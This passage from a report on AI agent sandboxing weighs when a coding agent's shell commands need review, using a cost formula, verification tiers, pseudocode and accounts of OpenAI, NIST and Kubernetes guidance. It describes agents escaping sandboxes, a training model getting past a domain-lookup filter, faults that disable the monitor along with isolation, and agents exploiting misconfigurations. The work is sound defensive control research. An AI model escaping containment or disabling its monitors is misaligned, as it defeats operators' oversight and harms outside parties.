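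Commands also differ in how likely they are to be harmful. In the tested and emptied sandbox, reviewing a class of commands is still worthwhile if more than about one in 2,800 of them is harmful. A lightweight first screen can therefore be useful even where reviewing every command is not worthwhile. OpenAI's monitoring works this way, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Lightweight classifiers screen most activity, a model reviews what they flag, and an investigating agent looks more closely at anything that model marks as suspicious. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the unflagged activity to the reviewing model to find what the classifiers miss.

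### Where the calculation can go wrong

The formula treats p and q as independent. That is reasonable for mistakes, since an agent that deletes the wrong directory does not weaken the sandbox. But the assumption is wrong for an agent that tries to escape, because the harmful command may be the one that breaks the isolation. Suppose one harmful command in ten is part of an escape attempt, and half of these attempts succeed even in sandboxes that passed the check. Then q is 0.05 for harmful commands, and a review in the emptied sandbox is worth 20 cents again.

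Long sessions make this worse because, as OpenAI wrote of its long-running model, persistence gives such models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. An operator should therefore estimate q for the most capable agent that will use the sandbox, over the full time it will run.

Rare, very large losses are another problem. Suppose some sandbox failures cost $100 million instead of $50,000. If one failure in 10,000 is that large, a review in the tested and emptied sandbox is worth $0.0064, and the harness can still drop it. If one failure in 100 is that large, a review is worth almost $0.09. Hardly any operators have seen enough sandbox failures to know which frequency is closer to the truth.

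Small samples also make p uncertain. An operator who has seen no harm in 3,000 commands still can't rule out a harm rate of up to about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the review would be worth 5.6 cents.

Many of the largest losses also fall on outsiders. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026. About half affected an outside party. An operator who includes only their own losses will set L_out and L_in too low.

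thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, accepts some expected damage from AI training if it is well within the company's ability to pay and the company does pay. If the damage is unbounded, thezvi considers that potentially a very different situation. The same limit suits this formula. It works for losses that an operator can estimate and compensate, such as a deleted directory or a week of lost work. If a failure could be catastrophic, it is better to remove the access that makes it possible than to argue about the value of a two-cent review.

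### One fault that disables both protections

The formula also assumes that review works equally well whether or not isolation has failed. In practice one fault can disable the sandbox and the monitor together. If the harness runs in the same container as the agent, code that gains root there may be able to rewrite the harness's rules and delete its logs. A more careful version of the left-hand side separates the two cases:

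p × (q × d_out × L_out + d_in × L_in)

Here d_out is the share of harmful commands that review stops when isolation has failed, and d_in is the share it stops when isolation holds. If every fault in the sandbox also disables the review, then d_out = 0, and a review in the untested sandbox is worth 4 cents instead of 24. The expected loss is also higher, which is a reason to move the reviewer to a separate machine.

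If a harness skips its checks because the backend is named `docker`, a container that fails to isolate the agent runs without those checks too. A rule based on verified properties has the same weakness if the verification is wrong, so some protections should stay on regardless of the verification result.

OpenAI has built one such protection, a stop control that halts a research workload's model output within 35 seconds. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not rely on each workload to implement its own shutdown. OpenAI's monitoring has also worked at least once after containment failed. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model in training got past the filter on domain-name lookups in September, the monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began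 reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. All of this comes from OpenAI's own account.

Podala Narasimha duplicates rules for the same reason. In the proposed Kubernetes design, an agent may not shut down a service by setting its number of running copies to zero. Both the gateway between the agent and its tools and the Kubernetes server enforce this rule. If the agent steals a credential and bypasses the gateway, the server still refuses the request. To test whether the layers work independently, the paper proposes switching off the upper layers one at a time and confirming that the layer below prevents the harm by itself. It leaves these tests to future work, so the layers' independence is still an assumption.

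### Tiers

Few operators will calculate the value of reviewing each command. A small number of tiers is easier to use and audit. The tiers in the table below are based on the seven sandbox properties, and each tier adds requirements to the one above it.

| Tier | What someone must have verified | Checks that may be relaxed | Checks that remain before a command runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | None | Model review of all but a short list of harmless commands, and human approval for destructive ones |
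| Host protected | Kernel boundary, host files, privileges, resource limits | Human approval of commands that are dangerous only to the host | Model review, because code may still misuse credentials or contact outsiders |
| Sealed | Egress limited to named download sources, and no working credentials | Model review of commands that a cheap screen does not flag | Review of flagged commands, and a snapshot of any work that exists only in the sandbox |
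| Disposable | Persistence, and only copies of data inside | All review before commands run | None |
| Every tier | | | Logs kept outside the sandbox, deny rules, records of egress, and review of files before anyone uses them elsewhere |

The sandbox in the worked example moves through three of these tiers. It is unverified when it has only a name, host protected once it passes the check, and sealed once the operator removes the credentials and limits egress.

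The handling of the command `rm -rf build && pip install examplepkg` depends on the environment. In an unverified container, a model reviews it and a person approves the deletion. In a host-protected sandbox, the model still reviews it, because the package could steal a GitHub token. In a sealed sandbox, the package's installation code can run without review, because it can't find a token or send one anywhere. The recursive deletion would still trigger a review, but the snapshot is a more dependable safeguard because it also covers deletions that a script performs without a recognisable command. In a disposable sandbox, the whole command runs immediately.

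The protections in the last row stay on because isolation does not remove the risks they address. For example, a deny rule against `git push --force` protects a remote repository. Reviewers can use egress records to see whether an agent used a permitted site in an unexpected way. Even after a disposable session, someone has to review `examplepkg` before it becomes a dependency of the real project.

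A TechRadar article recommends keeping logs out of the agent's reach, treating the agent's account of its actions as a claim and not as evidence, and using the logs of the systems the agent contacts. For example, GitHub's record of a token's use would survive even if the agent took over the harness.

The tiers are stricter than some current products. Cursor runs shell commands in its sandbox without sending them to its classifier. By default, a sandboxed command can read files outside the project and contact many sites, including GitHub and, as in Docker Sandboxes, every address ending in `googleapis.com`. A command could therefore send out a key from the user's home directory. The sandbox also shares the host's kernel. By the table's criteria, it would remain unverified, and its commands would still need review.

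Users can narrow the gap with two Cursor settings. One, added in October 2026, limits what sandboxed commands can read to the project and the system files that common tools need. The other replaces the default list of sites with the user's own. These changes would prevent the theft described above much more reliably, although the kernel would still be shared. An operator who uses the agent only on their own code, with no hostile text in the session, could reasonably relax the first requirement and accept a shared kernel. This means tolerating a higher q, so the operator should make the decision deliberately and write it down.

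An operator that removes review before execution can still have a model review a random sample of commands afterwards, as OpenAI does with its 5%. Sampling works better when there are many commands. With p = 0.0001, a 5% sample of a million commands would contain about five harmful ones, enough to notice a problem, but a 5% sample of 3,000 commands would probably contain none. A small operator gets more from reviewing whole sessions that were unusually long or expensive, or that triggered a deny rule.

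### Missing and expired evidence

A harness often lacks current evidence of whether a property holds. The provider may not offer attestation, a test may have failed to run, or someone may have changed the container since the last check. In these cases the harness should treat the property as absent.

This is stricter than the formula requires. Missing evidence does not prove that a sandbox is unsound, so under the formula it only returns q to 0.05, its value before the check. But a review is worth twelve times its cost at that value, so the harness would make the same decision. Missing evidence can also be a sign of a problem, because a fault that breaks the isolation may stop the test from reporting. If the harness treated a missing result as a pass, an attacker could get the exemption by blocking the test.

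The whole rule is short enough to write as pseudocode:

```
decide(command, sandbox):
    if the outside log cannot record the command:
        return STOP
    if a deny rule matches the command:
        return REFUSE

    verified = empty set
    for each property in PROPERTIES:
        e = latest evidence for (sandbox.id, property)
        if e exists
           and e.passed
           and now < e.expiry
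           and e.configuration == read_configuration(sandbox):
            add property to verified

    tier = UNVERIFIED
    for each t in TIERS, from fewest requirements to most:
        if verified contains everything t requires:
            tier = t

    if tier requires review of this command:
        return REVIEW
    return RUN
```

The evidence applies to one sandbox, and the backend's name does not appear anywhere. The evidence is valid until it expires or the sandbox's configuration no longer matches the one that was verified. If a colleague attaches the container to a network at 9:05, the next configuration check, at 9:10, fails and the sandbox returns to unverified. The operator has to cancel the evidence by hand, or rely on a short expiry time, for changes that the configuration does not record, such as a new advisory about the container runtime.

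The first two lines deal with a failure of the monitoring itself. US government guidance is similar. In October 2026, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering as well as unintended activity. Before restarting agents, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs, egress lists and shutdown mechanisms all work. For a single coding agent on a laptop, stopping the session when a log breaks causes little disruption. A company with thousands of agents would need spare logging capacity, or it would be tempted to remove the shutdown rule after the first outage.

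### Objections to verifying properties

Verification adds software, settings and tests that can be wrong. Pirch and colleagues found that several protections failed in practice in the four agents they studied, and that operating the agents securely required detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration. Asking users to verify seven properties could add to that burden. Podala Narasimha lists policy drift among the remaining risks of a layered design, because many separate policies have to stay consistent.

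A more serious danger is that the operator overestimates the check. Suppose the check in the worked example catches only half of unsound sandboxes, but the operator believes it catches 98%. About 2.6% of the sandboxes that pass are unsound, and a review in the emptied sandbox is worth about ten cents. The harness skips the review because, using the 98% figure, it calculates a value of about half a cent. An operator with no check would have kept the review and been safer.

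Operators can guard against this by testing the check on sandboxes with deliberate faults, such as a writable host directory or a forgotten token, and counting how many it catches. In the worked example, the check needs to catch a little over 91% of faults for the harness to drop the review. If it caught all of about 33 planted faults, the operator could be 95% confident that it meets this standard, provided that the planted faults resemble those that occur in practice. To be equally confident of a 98% catch rate, the operator would need the check to catch all of about 149. A single user will not run this test, but the developer of a harness could run it once on a standard configuration, and the result would serve everyone who uses that configuration.

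A second objection is that a name is enough if one operator controls the whole configuration. A company might build one sandbox image, fix its mounts and egress rules, and prevent employees from changing either. If the company has tested that configuration, the name `company-sandbox` identifies it as well as a list of properties would, and a rule based on the name is simpler. Cursor already supports part of this arrangement, because local settings cannot weaken a team administrator's sandbox policies.

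The objection is correct in these conditions, but the name then only stands for evidence that someone has collected. The name should include a version, so that an updated image does not inherit the old one's test results, and the harness should refuse to apply it to any sandbox the company did not build. Hermes's `docker` does not meet these conditions because each user can add mounts, credentials and network options without changing the name.

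Relying on a name is also less risky when the name adds restrictions. In Podala Narasimha's sample policy, an agent can restart a service only in an area of the cluster whose name begins with `prod-`, and only with human approval. If someone misnamed a production area, the agent could not restart services there, which is inconvenient but safe, whereas a wrong name in Hermes switches checks off.

The third objection is *risk compensation*, the tendency to take more risks when one feels better protected. An operator who learns that a sandbox has passed its tests may feel safe adding a GitHub token or opening the network, often with good reason. For example, Podala Narasimha notes that blocking egress by default breaks tools that fetch documentation. In the worked example, a token that brings L_in back to $500 would again make a review worth more than it costs, even though the isolation is as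 good as before.

The pseudocode partly addresses this objection, because adding a credential changes the configuration and the sandbox loses its tier until someone retests it. An operator can still respond by weakening the tier's requirements. It helps if the harness displays the consequence of each request, for example, "Adding this token will turn command review back on." Podala Narasimha's design sends a sandbox's requests for internet access through an inspecting proxy and requires human approval. Credentials that expire after a single task also keep access from building up.

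### Guidance from OWASP and Kubernetes

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, listed the ten main risks of agentic applications in December 2025. Podala Narasimha adapts OWASP's work into ten threats to agents on Kubernetes, including hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory and runaway loops, and assigns seven layers of protection to them. Isolating the code is a primary protection against only one of the ten, untrusted code and its escape from the sandbox, and it helps with two others. These assignments are judgments, not measurements, but they support treating a kernel boundary as one requirement among several.

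The same paper uses a rule of thumb that Willison popularised and Meta formalised as the "Agents Rule of Two". Serious harm typically requires a session that combines untrusted input, access to sensitive data or privileged actions, and a way to communicate externally or change state. Removing any one of the three limits what an attacker can achieve. In the sealed tier, the package index still supplies untrusted input, but the agent has no credentials and no general way to send data out.

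Podala Narasimha also proposes tiers, based on the type of action and where it takes effect. An agent may read anything without asking, and may always propose a change for a person to merge. It may change development systems directly, but it needs approval to change production systems and may not delete production workloads at all. This fills a gap in the sandbox tiers, because even a perfectly sealed sandbox doesn't limit the effects of an agent whose job is to restart production services. An operator could use both schemes, setting the checks on code by the sandbox's properties and the checks on outside actions by their possible effects.

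In this design, a person's approval applies only to the exact tool and arguments approved, and it expires, so the agent cannot reuse it for something else. A separate mechanism hands the task to a person after repeated failures or refusals. This could be useful at every tier, because a series of refused commands may be the first sign that an agent is looking for a way around a limit.

### NIST's work on agents

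In January 2026, NIST asked the public how to secure AI agents, including how to constrain and monitor an agent's access to the environment it works in. The request, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, covered both attacks such as prompt injection and models that do harm without an attacker.

In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices that refer to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, the term US agencies now have to use. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes their advice on preparation, which is to give agents the least access they need, use infrastructure only once, and send network traffic through a monitored gateway with a strict allowlist. Operators should also expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. In the formula, this means planning for a high q whenever a capable agent behaves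 harmfully.

Under the practices, a control incident is one in which an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed. Actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed, so they fall outside the definition. A harness builder should not copy that distinction when setting monitoring, because a stolen token does the same damage whether the idea to steal it came from a web page or from the agent.

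NIST followed on 27 October with ten principles for managing agents' identities and permissions. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) reports that agents should have minimal, temporary and revocable access and leave records they cannot alter. Organisations should apply the principles according to the risk of the agent's transactions, its environment, and the data, tools and skills it can use. This report takes a similar approach, giving what a sandbox contains as much weight as how well it is isolated. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully satisfy every principle.

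NIST plans to examine how monitoring and logging should change for AI systems and may update its guide to managing logs, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. For now, official guidance supports restricting agents and keeping records, but operators have to decide for themselves how many commands to review.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define *safety cases* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. A tier assignment is a very small safety case, since it lists the evidence that certain checks are unnecessary for a particular sandbox.

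On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* made the much larger proposal that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. In such a run, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, often in a sandbox. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

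The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main measures in the proposal, which covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the proposal, developers should avoid rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks. They should attack their own sandboxes with versions of the model taken from the training run, and test every service the model could access. Monitoring should catch as many misaligned actions as possible, alert a person and pause the run automatically. Transcripts should go into storage that nobody can overwrite.

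In the formula, better alignment lowers p, containment lowers q, and monitoring raises d. An operator who considers only containment has to assume values for p and d. The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models, so it does not directly settle how to monitor a coding agent on a user's computer.

thezvi considers the full list a good one that would be far ahead of current practice, but not sufficient as a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One suggested addition is to count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it. This would also improve the estimates that a tiered system depends on. A blocked escape costs nothing, but it is evidence that p and q are both higher for that agent than the operator assumed.

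In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concluded from the Hugging Face incident that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. During training, OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, so it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access, inside restricted sandboxes and virtual machines, and has its strongest models continually try to break out of them. As a model gains wider access in later use, alignment and controls in the surrounding system become more important.

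OpenAI thus monitors models closely in its most restrictive sandboxes, while Hermes drops checks in an ordinary container. The formula can justify either close monitoring or none, depending on the agent and its surroundings. An unreleased model that may search for a way out has a high and uncertain p, and its escape could harm many people. A released coding agent in a disposable container has a low p and little to damage. Hermes's rule would treat both the same if they ran on a backend called `docker`.
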